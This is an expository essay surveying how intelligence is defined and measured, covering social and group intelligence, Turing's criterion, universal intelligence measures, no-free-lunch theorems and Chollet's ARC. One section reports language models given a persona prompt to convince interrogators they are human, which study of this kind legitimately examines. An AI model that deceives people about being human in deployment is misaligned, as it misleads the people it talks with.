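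Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i) Σ w(l) × R(π, i, l, μ)

Here μ is an environment, i a position in it, l a line-up, and R the reward that agent π can expect. The tester chooses each weight w. An agent that is open and generous but earns little reward does not count as socially intelligent, and charisma would count only through the reward it brings.

A task can involve several agents without being social. Suppose two agents escape from separate mazes and each receives the average of their scores. Their rewards are linked, but neither agent can affect what the other does. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose two checks. Action dependency is how much an agent's actions change when the set of participating agents changes, and reward dependency is how much its reward changes. A good social test should have both.

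They aim to "subtract" the problems that general intelligence can solve on its own, and those where intelligence of any kind is useless, by leaving both out of the test. General intelligence can still help with the remaining problems, since an agent that reasons well will often predict its rivals well too. They also ask whether social and general intelligence can be fully separated, or whether general intelligence is the special case in which other agents hardly matter.

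### When a new partner reverses the ranking

In a game of ten rounds, two players each choose left or right, and both earn a point whenever they choose the same side. Agent A always chooses left. Agent B chooses left in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

One possible partner always goes right. A never matches it, while B misses once and then matches it nine times. Another partner alternates, beginning with right. A matches this partner five times, but B never matches it because B is always one move behind.

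| | Steady partner | Alternating partner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 7 |

B scores higher with the steady partner, and A scores higher with the alternating one. If the steady partner has a weight of p and the alternating partner 1 − p, A's average is 5(1 − p) and B's is 9p, so B leads when p is above 5/14, or about 36%. A plays the same way with anyone, so its action dependency is zero, yet it wins in one of the two line-ups.

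Agent C starts like B but also remembers what its partner did after each move, and expects the same to happen again. It needs three rounds to work out the alternating partner's pattern and then matches it seven times. C does at least as well as A and B with either partner, so it never ranks below them, however the partners are weighted. The mix of partners matters when comparing agents like A and B, which each do better with a different partner.

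### Other agents as part of the environment

A common reply is that other agents need no special treatment. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. They treat other agents as part of the environment, which an agent observes and influences in the same way as everything else there. If predicting and influencing other agents brings more reward, an agent that maximises reward will learn to do it. It may even do better than game theory's equilibrium strategies by exploiting its opponents' mistakes, as the lone agent with extra memory did in the Minority Game.

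A reward-based definition can account for society, despite claims to the contrary, because it treats an agent's partner as part of the environment. The matching game with a steady partner and the same game with an alternating partner are two different environments. Universal intelligence includes both, so A and B each get a definite score.

Treating the partner as part of the environment replaces the choice of partner with a choice of how much weight each partner gets. If the program for the steady partner is one bit shorter than the other, that partner gets twice the weight, and B leads A by 6 points to about 1.7. If the program for the alternating partner is one bit shorter, A leads B by about 3.3 points to 3. Silver and colleagues didn't need to choose weights because their hypothesis is about how abilities arise, not how to rank the agents that have them.

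### The intelligence of groups

A group can also be an agent, since it receives information and acts. In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) asks whether a group of machines can be more intelligent than its most intelligent member. In simple cases it clearly can. If three members are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same errors.

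*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports a general factor in human groups. In the research, 699 people worked on varied tasks in groups of two to five, and groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the most intelligent member. It was higher in groups that had members who were good at reading emotions, shared the conversation more equally, or included more women.

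Critics dispute both the factor and its explanation. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single factor. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and attributed about 80% of the differences between groups to members' individual IQs. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking or from a higher proportion of women.

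*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a robust general factor, which was predicted better by how a group worked together than by its members' individual skill. The paper used much more data than the critics had, although Woolley and another researcher from the original study also worked on it.

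If the larger analysis is right, the sum of individual scores predicts a team's performance poorly. Individuals can still have intelligence of their own. A measure can score the group as one agent and each member as another, though the group's score and a member's score describe different things.

### Social and academic scores of language models

In 2024, language models' social scores appeared to diverge from their academic ones. In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about real personal problems posted on Reddit. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 55.2%. The more advanced GPT-4 scored 54.4%, although it led GPT-3.5 by 81.3% to 67.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Across the models, social scores correlated less with academic scores than the academic scores did with one another.

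Many of the errors came from what Xu and colleagues describe as superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance however badly someone had behaved. Telling a model to be disagreeable could help. One version of Llama 2 scored 52% with that instruction and 47% when told to be agreeable.

The answer key may explain part of the divergence. GPT-3.5 wrote the correct answers by summarising the five most popular replies to each post, and it also wrote some of the wrong ones. This could have favoured GPT-3.5 when it took the test. Popular advice on a forum is also a doubtful standard for how best to handle a relationship.

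The low scores came from an early generation of models. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six later models. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the original studies. These tests had different questions and answer keys from the earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how far the later models' social and academic scores still differ.

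Neither study put a model in a social environment in the sense that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo require. The people in the questions never react to the chosen answer, so a model can score well without interacting with anyone.

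## Intelligence as something that depends on its judges

Pfungst's explanation of how Clever Hans got his answers showed that spectators had been wrong to credit the horse with arithmetic. But some philosophers and psychologists think human judgement is part of what "intelligent" means, because calling something intelligent always expresses a human response to it or compares it with a human standard. If they are right, a definition that left out human judgement would not define intelligence.

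### Turing's "emotional concept"

Alan Turing proposed a view of this kind in 1948, in a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Its last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote that whether we see a thing's behaviour as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are less tempted to see intelligence in it.

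The report then describes an experiment in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a "paper machine", a second person who works out each move by following written rules. Turing had tried something similar and thought the judge might find it quite difficult to tell the two apart. In 1950, his *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* extended the game to typed conversation on almost any subject. An interrogator questions a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the person.

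Proudfoot (2022) argues in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that Turing's imitation game tests the interrogator's reaction to the machine, and that for Turing this reaction is part of what intelligence is. Philosophers call concepts that depend on such reactions response-dependent. Proudfoot rejects the usual behaviourist reading, in which a machine thinks if it behaves as a thinker would. The game would be a strange way to test behaviour, since a tester could simply give the machine a set of tasks.

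In Proudfoot's version of Turing's criterion, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. An average interrogator is not an expert on machines. The words "in the actual world" exclude imaginary devices such as Block's giant table of replies. A computer appears intelligent if it fools the interrogator at least as often as a man pretending to be a woman does in the same kind of game. Meeting this condition is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.

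Bernardo Gonçalves disputes this reading and takes "emotional" to refer to people's prejudice against thinking machines. He also objects that Proudfoot's criterion would reward a machine built only to deceive. Proudfoot replies that nothing suggests such a machine would do better than others. In early Turing test contests, interrogators were so afraid of embarrassment that they would rather mistake a person for a machine than the reverse.

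Turing called it absurd to answer the question "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll. His test instead depends on how people respond under controlled conditions, which remove some of their biases. For example, the machine is hidden so that its inability "to shine in beauty competitions" cannot count against it. Hiding it also excludes the charisma of looks and voice, although charming writing can still influence the judges.

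### Red, weight and water

The usual example of a response-dependent concept is colour. On this view, being red is nothing more than looking red to people with normal sight in daylight. A judge can still be wrong. Someone who sees a white wall under a red lamp may call it red, but they are mistaken because it would look white to people with normal sight in daylight.

Weight, by contrast, does not depend on people's judgments. A small box feels heavier than a large box of the same weight. If everyone who lifted the small box overestimated its weight, they would all be wrong, and a scale would show it.

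If intelligence is like colour, its definition has to mention judges, though it can exclude biased judges and bad conditions. If it is like weight, judges are just a poor way to measure it, and a better instrument could replace them. Errors by judges fit both views, because people misjudge colours as well as weights. Disagreement is better evidence that intelligence depends on its judges if it persists after they know all the facts about an agent and about what influenced them, because they are then applying different standards. If they would change their minds on learning what influenced them, they were mistaken by their own standards.

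Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, accepts that Turing had a response-dependent concept of intelligence but compares intelligence to water instead of colour. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but something is water only if it consists of H₂O. A liquid that only seemed like water would not count. Similarly, a machine that an interrogator judges intelligent counts as intelligent provisionally, on the presumption that it has the right kind of internal computation. If it turns out not to, we can withdraw the verdict.

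Wheeler gives two reasons for preferring this model. Turing thought that AI experts may wrongly deny that a machine is intelligent because they understand how it works. On the colour model, the experts are wrong only because they disagree with people who know less, which seems a poor explanation of their mistake. The colour model may also be circular. We can explain what it is to be red by referring to sensations of red, which are not themselves red. But judging whether a machine is intelligent itself uses intelligence, so the definition relies on what it is supposed to explain.

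Judges have a smaller role in the water model than in Proudfoot's account. They help us find out what "intelligence" refers to, but we could later correct their judgements using an account of the underlying computation. Nobody has identified a kind of computation that all intelligent things share, so the model cannot yet replace the judges.

### Resemblance to a prototype

In 1979 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that "intelligent person" is a concept like "chair", with no list of features that every example must have. People have in mind a prototype, an imagined ideal, and call someone intelligent to the extent that the person resembles it. The prototype might be articulate, logical, well informed, sensible, witty and inventive. One person could have the first three qualities and another the last three, and both would be fairly intelligent despite having little in common.

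Neisser based this on research into ordinary categories. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis took up the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word refers to may resemble one another as members of a family do, without all sharing a common element. They found this pattern in categories such as fruit and vehicles. The more typical a member was of its category, the more features it shared with the other members.

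On Neisser's account, wit, good sense and perhaps charm belong in a measure of intelligence if they are part of the prototype of an intelligent person. The prototype exists only in people's minds, so people with different prototypes can rank the same two individuals differently without either group making a mistake.

The evidence for prototypes is weaker than it first seemed. *Family Resemblances* and related work relied partly on the fact that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others. *What some concepts might not be* reports that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. People's sense that one person is a better example of intelligence than another may only reflect how they recognise intelligence quickly, so it doesn't show that intelligence has no definition.

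### What different cultures count as intelligent

If intelligence depends on a human standard, that standard may vary from place to place. Around 1980, Robert Sternberg and colleagues asked Americans in a railway station, a supermarket and a college library to list behaviour typical of intelligent and unintelligent people. Other people then rated the listed behaviours. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers called practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the wider world. Experts on intelligence gave similar ratings overall, but social competence was more prominent in laypeople's views.

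*On Human Intelligence* describes larger differences between cultures. Western accounts of intelligence stress mental speed, while some other cultures value depth and are suspicious of work done very quickly. The Confucian tradition emphasises benevolence and doing what is right. It resembles the Western view in some respects, such as the idea that an intelligent person works hard at learning and enjoys it.

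Research in Africa has found standards of intelligence that include responsibility towards others. In Kenya, Elena Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues found that Luo villagers used four main words for aspects of intelligence. *Rieko* covers knowledge and skill, including what children learn at school. The other three words cover respect and consideration for others, initiative, and knowing how to handle everyday problems. In Zambia, the Chewa word *nzelu* combines cleverness with wisdom and responsibility. Robert Serpell asked Chewa adults which of the children in their village they would trust with various tasks, such as carrying an important message. Their choices had little relation to the children's scores on cognitive tests.

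These differences would probably remain even if everyone had the same information. A Chewa adult who learned that an irresponsible boy had an excellent test score could accept the score and still deny that he had *nzelu*. The cultural research is therefore better evidence that intelligence depends on its judges than a list of people's errors would be.

But a common ability could exist even though usage varies. Translating *nzelu* as "intelligence" may be inexact. If one language has a word for cleverness and another has a word for cleverness combined with responsibility, speakers of both can agree about which children are clever. The Luo and American conceptions both include knowledge and the ability to solve problems. The cultures may differ mainly in which other good qualities they group with these.

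Test results support the existence of something that doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". Neisser and other psychologists report in their review *Intelligence* (1996) that test scores are quite stable over a person's life. Like g, the scores also predict success at school and work, but in a village that gave its responsible jobs to children with *nzelu*, *nzelu* might predict success better than a test score. The common ability also need not be an inborn capacity underlying the scores. Linn (1989), drawing on the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys, calls intelligence in that sense "an imaginary entity".

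### Judging strangers

People's impressions of a stranger's intelligence are only slightly better than guesses. In a study Peter Borkenau and Anette Liebler published in 1993, strangers rated people after watching a short film of them entering a room and reading a weather report aloud. The ratings were related to the readers' scores on an intelligence test, but only when the film had sound. Strangers can evidently learn something about a person's ability from how fluently they read, but little from how they look and move.

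People tend to rate attractive strangers as more intelligent, although attractiveness has at most a weak relation to intelligence test scores. This is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises a judge's ratings of others. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after army officers had rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be.

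Averaging ratings from many judges reduces random error but doesn't remove a halo effect that the judges share. Suppose 25 judges rate a handsome man's intelligence, and their ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The random error in the average then has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2 points. But if his looks add 5 points to every rating, they also add 5 points to the average. Agreement among judges can therefore reflect a shared bias.

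Beliefs about who wrote something can also affect how people judge it. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a model had written it, whoever the real author was. They guessed the source better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Text length and typing errors also influenced them.

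Halo effects do not support the view that intelligence depends on its judges. An interviewer who discovered that a candidate's looks had raised a rating of the candidate's intelligence would normally regard the rating as a mistake. The remedy is to remove the source of bias by hiding the candidate's face or the author's name. Halo effects would support judge-dependence only if judges thought that good looks were part of being intelligent.

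### The Turing test with and without a persona

Language models have passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with two groups, 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after up to five minutes decided which was the person. Interrogators who could not tell them apart would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

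Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. In the short prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added recent news and information about the game. In the persona prompt, they also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

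| | Students chose the machine | Online participants chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

Across both groups, the persona raised the rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human from 36% to 73%, so they chose it much more often than they chose the actual human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a version in which every conversation lasted 15 minutes. With the persona, the newer GPT-5 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 reached 56%, while ELIZA reached only 17%. A short time limit therefore doesn't explain the models' success.

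GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and capacity for reasoning under both prompts. The persona changed its manner, which was enough to turn a clear failure into a clear pass. The interrogators' methods help explain why. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned the style of the language. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of being human.

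Jones and Bergen deny that the persona undermines the result. They argue that every program needs instructions, and that further training could build the same behaviour into a model. A simple trick may stop a model from failing for a superficial reason, but to win, the model still has to seem more human than the person it competes with. This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, but a weaker defence of the test as a measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems.

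The persona may also hide the model's inability to choose a suitable one itself. A model that understood its interrogators well would have chosen one when told to seem human. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so some of the social skill was theirs. They did not tell the human competitors to adopt a persona, and they suggest that people might have done equally well with the same instructions.

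Interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of a human and a machine, and both ideas can change. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland that a language model passed. The model benefited both from its fluent Finnish and from judges who underestimated what a model could reproduce. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of the games against bots.

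This is a problem for Proudfoot's criterion. Normal colour vision changes little from one decade to the next, so a definition of red that refers to "normal observers" stays stable, but the average interrogator's beliefs about AI can change within a year. If people learned to recognise GPT-4.5's habits, the same program would stop meeting the criterion without having changed. Proudfoot could reply that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that a machine lacks intelligence, and a machine that met it once was intelligent. But then a machine could qualify because its first interrogators were badly informed, and better-informed ones could never reverse the verdict.

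Someone who thinks intelligence is like weight can explain all these results more simply. The interrogators used manner as evidence of humanity, and the persona made that evidence misleading. Most of them would presumably have changed their verdict if they had seen the prompt. But their mistake was about which witness was human, so it doesn't show whether they would have called the machine intelligent.

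### Rankings by preference votes

AI developers also rely on human judges to rank models by how useful their answers are. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, a user types a request, receives answers from two models and votes for the better one or a tie. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that the site hides the models' names, so a company's reputation cannot influence the vote.

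Counting each model's wins would be unfair to those that faced strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives every model a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Leaving out ties, suppose A wins 75% of its votes against B, and B wins 75% against C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results, because 9/12 and 3/4 are both 75%. The formula then predicts that A would win 9/10 of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared. In practice, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The published rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant, so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

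If voters' preferences form a cycle like Condorcet's, the formula does not show it. The formula also combines voters with different tastes. If 60% of voters want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, a model that answers briefly beats an equally accurate one that answers in detail. A different group of voters could reverse the ranking without either group being wrong.

In 2024 the organisers corrected for style by adding terms to the formula that account for differences between the two answers in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. They estimated the effect of each difference from the votes, and length had the largest effect. Suppose model A has a lead of 100 points, its answers are usually 50% longer than its rivals', and the votes show that this extra length is worth 60 points. The corrected lead is 40 points, so A would be expected to win about 56% of votes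 when the answers are the same length.

Whether correcting for length makes the ranking more accurate depends on what the ranking is for. Length may be a confounding factor if the purpose is to measure ability, but it is part of what should be measured if the purpose is to find out which answers users prefer. Even when the purpose is to measure ability, votes for long answers can have different causes. Voters who choose a long answer because it looks thorough might change their votes on reflection, while those who choose it because it contains something they need would not. The correction treats both groups the same way, so it can remove credit for useful content as well as for padding.

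Other faults come from how the site is run, not from the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a random rating error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

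The companies also had unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights shared less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on mixtures with increasing amounts of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company could use such data to fit its models to the site's users without making the models better at anything else. The site had also quietly removed 205 of the 243 models, which can make the remaining ratings unreliable because it breaks assumptions behind the formula.

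Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that had models in the ranking and believed the site was showing them too rarely. They disclose this, and much of their evidence comes from public records of the votes. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. These changes would make the ranking a more accurate record of what its users prefer, but they would not change how those users judge.

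## Whether any choice of environments is neutral

Universal intelligence needs no judge, but someone has to choose the reference machine, just as someone has to choose an electorate for Alexander's comparator. If two reasonable choices can produce different rankings of the same agents, human judgement still affects the result through that choice.

Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in a second, while agent B earns 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments have 3 and 8 bits, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/256. A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/256, or about 0.113, and B scores 0.1/8 + 0.9/256, or about 0.016. On another machine the two program lengths are swapped, so B scores 0.113 and A scores 0.016, although both agents behave as before.

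This reversal is within the limit on how far program lengths can differ between machines. Each length changes by only 5 bits, and practical interpreters are longer than that.

### A prior that makes AIXI obey

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how harmful the choice of reference machine can be. Their proofs concern AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with, which depends on that machine.

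Leike and Hutter take any policy a computer could carry out, however bad, and define an environment that punishes departures from it. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments. Once the agent deviates, its reward drops to zero and stays there. They give this environment half of the total weight and add a scaled-down copy of the usual weights. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

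Suppose the scaled-down copy has a total weight of 0.005. AIXI then considers the punishing environment about 99% likely. While AIXI follows the policy, the punishing environment and the usual mixture produce the same observations and rewards, so no evidence can lower that probability. If AIXI disobeys, it can expect at most about 1% of the maximum reward. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than that from following the policy, and never learns whether disobeying would actually be punished.

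In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half.

This prior is admissible because a universal prior only has to give every environment in the set a positive weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The scaled-down copy keeps every environment's weight above zero. The punishing environment also belongs to the set, because a program can work out what the policy would do and compare it with what the agent did.

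AIXI with the dogmatic prior gets the highest possible score on a measure that uses the same prior. Since AIXI copies the policy until the remaining rewards count for little, the policy scores almost as high. Any computable policy can come close to the maximum in this way, including one that does nothing. The maximum may be low, though, because even the best agent can earn little more than the policy does on such a measure.

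AIXI can also score close to the minimum if its designer gives it a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy and a tester scores it on an ordinary machine. A tester can also leave AIXI unchanged and rig the measure, by giving 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

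Prediction is much less sensitive than action to the choice of reference machine, and a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. This is because a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

### One environment can decide the score

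Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already proved that a single environment can determine almost the whole score. For example, someone who wants that environment to be chess can build a machine on which the one-bit program 1 produces chess and every other useful program begins with eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together weigh less than 1/1,024.

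On this machine, Deep Blue would score about 1/2 if it won every game. An agent that lost every game would score less than 1/1,024, however well it did at everything else. This reverses Legg and Hutter's verdict that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence.

Hibbard also questions the preference for short programs on ordinary machines. When an agent is looking for a program to explain its observations, a shorter program is a better answer. But in an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so perhaps they should count for more. This is impossible with infinitely many environments, so he suggests limiting their size to leave a finite number.

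### The search for a natural machine

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose a machine whose shortest program is chess. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural and hope they will help others define a natural one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions one possible criterion, picking the universal machine with the fewest internal states.

Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines using only the relations between machines. He considered a random walk from one machine to another, in which a move is more likely if the interpreter it needs is short. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled down, the machines visited most often would be the natural ones. Müller found that no stable set of proportions exists.

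Another approach is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short interpreters, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. The requirement may not even exclude dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine in the example above needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. Imitation in the other direction requires a description of the policy, but the description is very short if the policy is to do nothing.

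Excluding contrived machines still leaves a choice among reasonable ones. Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, to make the test resemble the real world.

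Hibbard prefers an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe most of the physical world. He doesn't present this choice as neutral. He thinks a definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions that people develop by using their minds in the physical world.

### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness built a practical version of the measure to test how much the reference machine matters for real agents. They chose a programming language with only eight symbols and added an instruction that produces random values. They generated the environments as random programs. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the scores needed no further weighting. In each cycle the program read the agent's actions and produced a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. They reversed the sign of the rewards half of the time, so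 an agent acting at random would average zero.

They tested six agents:

- Random chose its actions at random.
- Freq recorded the average reward for each action and ignored its observations.
- Q(0) used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passed credit back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) was similar but adjusted its own learning rate.
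- MC-AIXI approximated AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

After 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents' scores rose in this order. When Legg and Veness gave MC-AIXI more simulations for planning, its score rose consistently. The results were similar when they changed the number of symbols on the tape, swapped the positions of the reward and observation, or allowed more computation.

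These results are good evidence that the measure can behave sensibly on a simple machine. But all the changes were minor variations on one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. The agents were also easy to rank, because most had some ability added to those of the previous agent. A harder test would include agents with different strengths, like A and B.

Even in this experiment, the human choice of trial length affected the ranking. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, while the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness suspect that the choice of environments explains why people did no better than simple Q-learning in an earlier test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues. Those environments had simple random patterns, which may suit algorithms better than people.

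### No free lunch when all problems count equally

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, show that all methods perform equally well on average if every problem counts equally. Equal weighting, which might seem the fairest way to avoid choosing weights, therefore can't rank one method above another by average performance.

Suppose a predictor is given the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. If all eight count equally, predicting that patterns will continue is right half the time, and so is predicting that they will break. If 000 and 111 each count three times as much as any other sequence, predicting that the pattern will continue after 11 is right three times out of four.

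Equal weights conflict with how people reason about the world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act. He considers finite environments that never return to the same state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. For any environment that gives a reward of 1 for an action in a certain state, there is another that differs only in giving 0 for that action in that state. The agent cannot tell the two apart until it has acted, and it cannot return to that state afterward. The high and low rewards therefore balance out. If 0 and 1 are the only possible rewards, every agent scores exactly 1/2.

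Researchers disagree about what the no-free-lunch theorems show. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorems would make general intelligence "essentially futile", which contradicts experience. It argues that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if nobody specifies in advance what kind. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly reports that a preference for simple patterns is enough to learn simple data.

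Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that such arguments assume the preference for simplicity and therefore don't contradict the theorems. He argues that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on, and doesn't claim that all problems are equally likely. Knowing that they aren't equally likely doesn't help by itself, because methods also perform equally well on average over every possible distribution of problems.

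Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who test the same set of methods on data they have held back. One adopts the method that did best, and the other adopts the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well. Yet Wolpert notes that nobody disputes testing theories on new data, although scientists often argue about preferences for simplicity. So everyone can be willing to make an assumption without proof. A preference for structured environments seems to be an assumption of this kind, but it is still compatible with reference machines that differ on A and B.

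### Skill gained from experience

François Chollet accepts that a useful test will be based on human knowledge and tries to state that knowledge openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that measuring skill alone is a mistake, because developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of training data. An engineer who works out how to solve an IQ problem and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but the program has not.

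OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, shows the effect of large amounts of data. It beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play, though it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days.

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differed from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and are given a new kind of puzzle. One solves 80% of the puzzles after 10 examples, and the other solves 85% after 10,000. The second program is more skilled, but the first would score higher on Chollet's measure because it learned far more efficiently.

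This requires everyone who takes the test to start from a known set of assumptions, or priors. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, explains that comparing people with machines requires listing the basic knowledge people bring, including simple geometry and number. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles based on such knowledge, though success on them may not carry over to other work.

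Chollet takes the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to ask how general human intelligence is. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, and psychologists validate the tests against outcomes that people value, such as success at school. The g factor therefore cannot show that human intelligence would work for every task in the universe. Chollet thinks that if human intelligence is broad but suited mainly to human tasks, AI research has to use those tasks as its reference.

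His proposal makes the human choices visible, so others can dispute them, but someone still has to select the range of tasks and the list of priors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. A system could also learn efficiently only from examples that suit it, so the choice of tasks could reverse a ranking under his proposal too.

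### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and treat it as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they see no principled way to list all of these and weigh them against one another. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give a very different score.

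Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI strange, because AI combines abilities in patterns people don't expect. For example, a change to a photograph too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to features people cannot see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

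They apply the same caution to successes. An AI's high IQ score doesn't establish broad ability, because the evidence linking IQ puzzles to other abilities comes from studies of people. People also succeed only in particular surroundings. Almost all of our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, and we cannot calculate 100 digits of pi in our heads.

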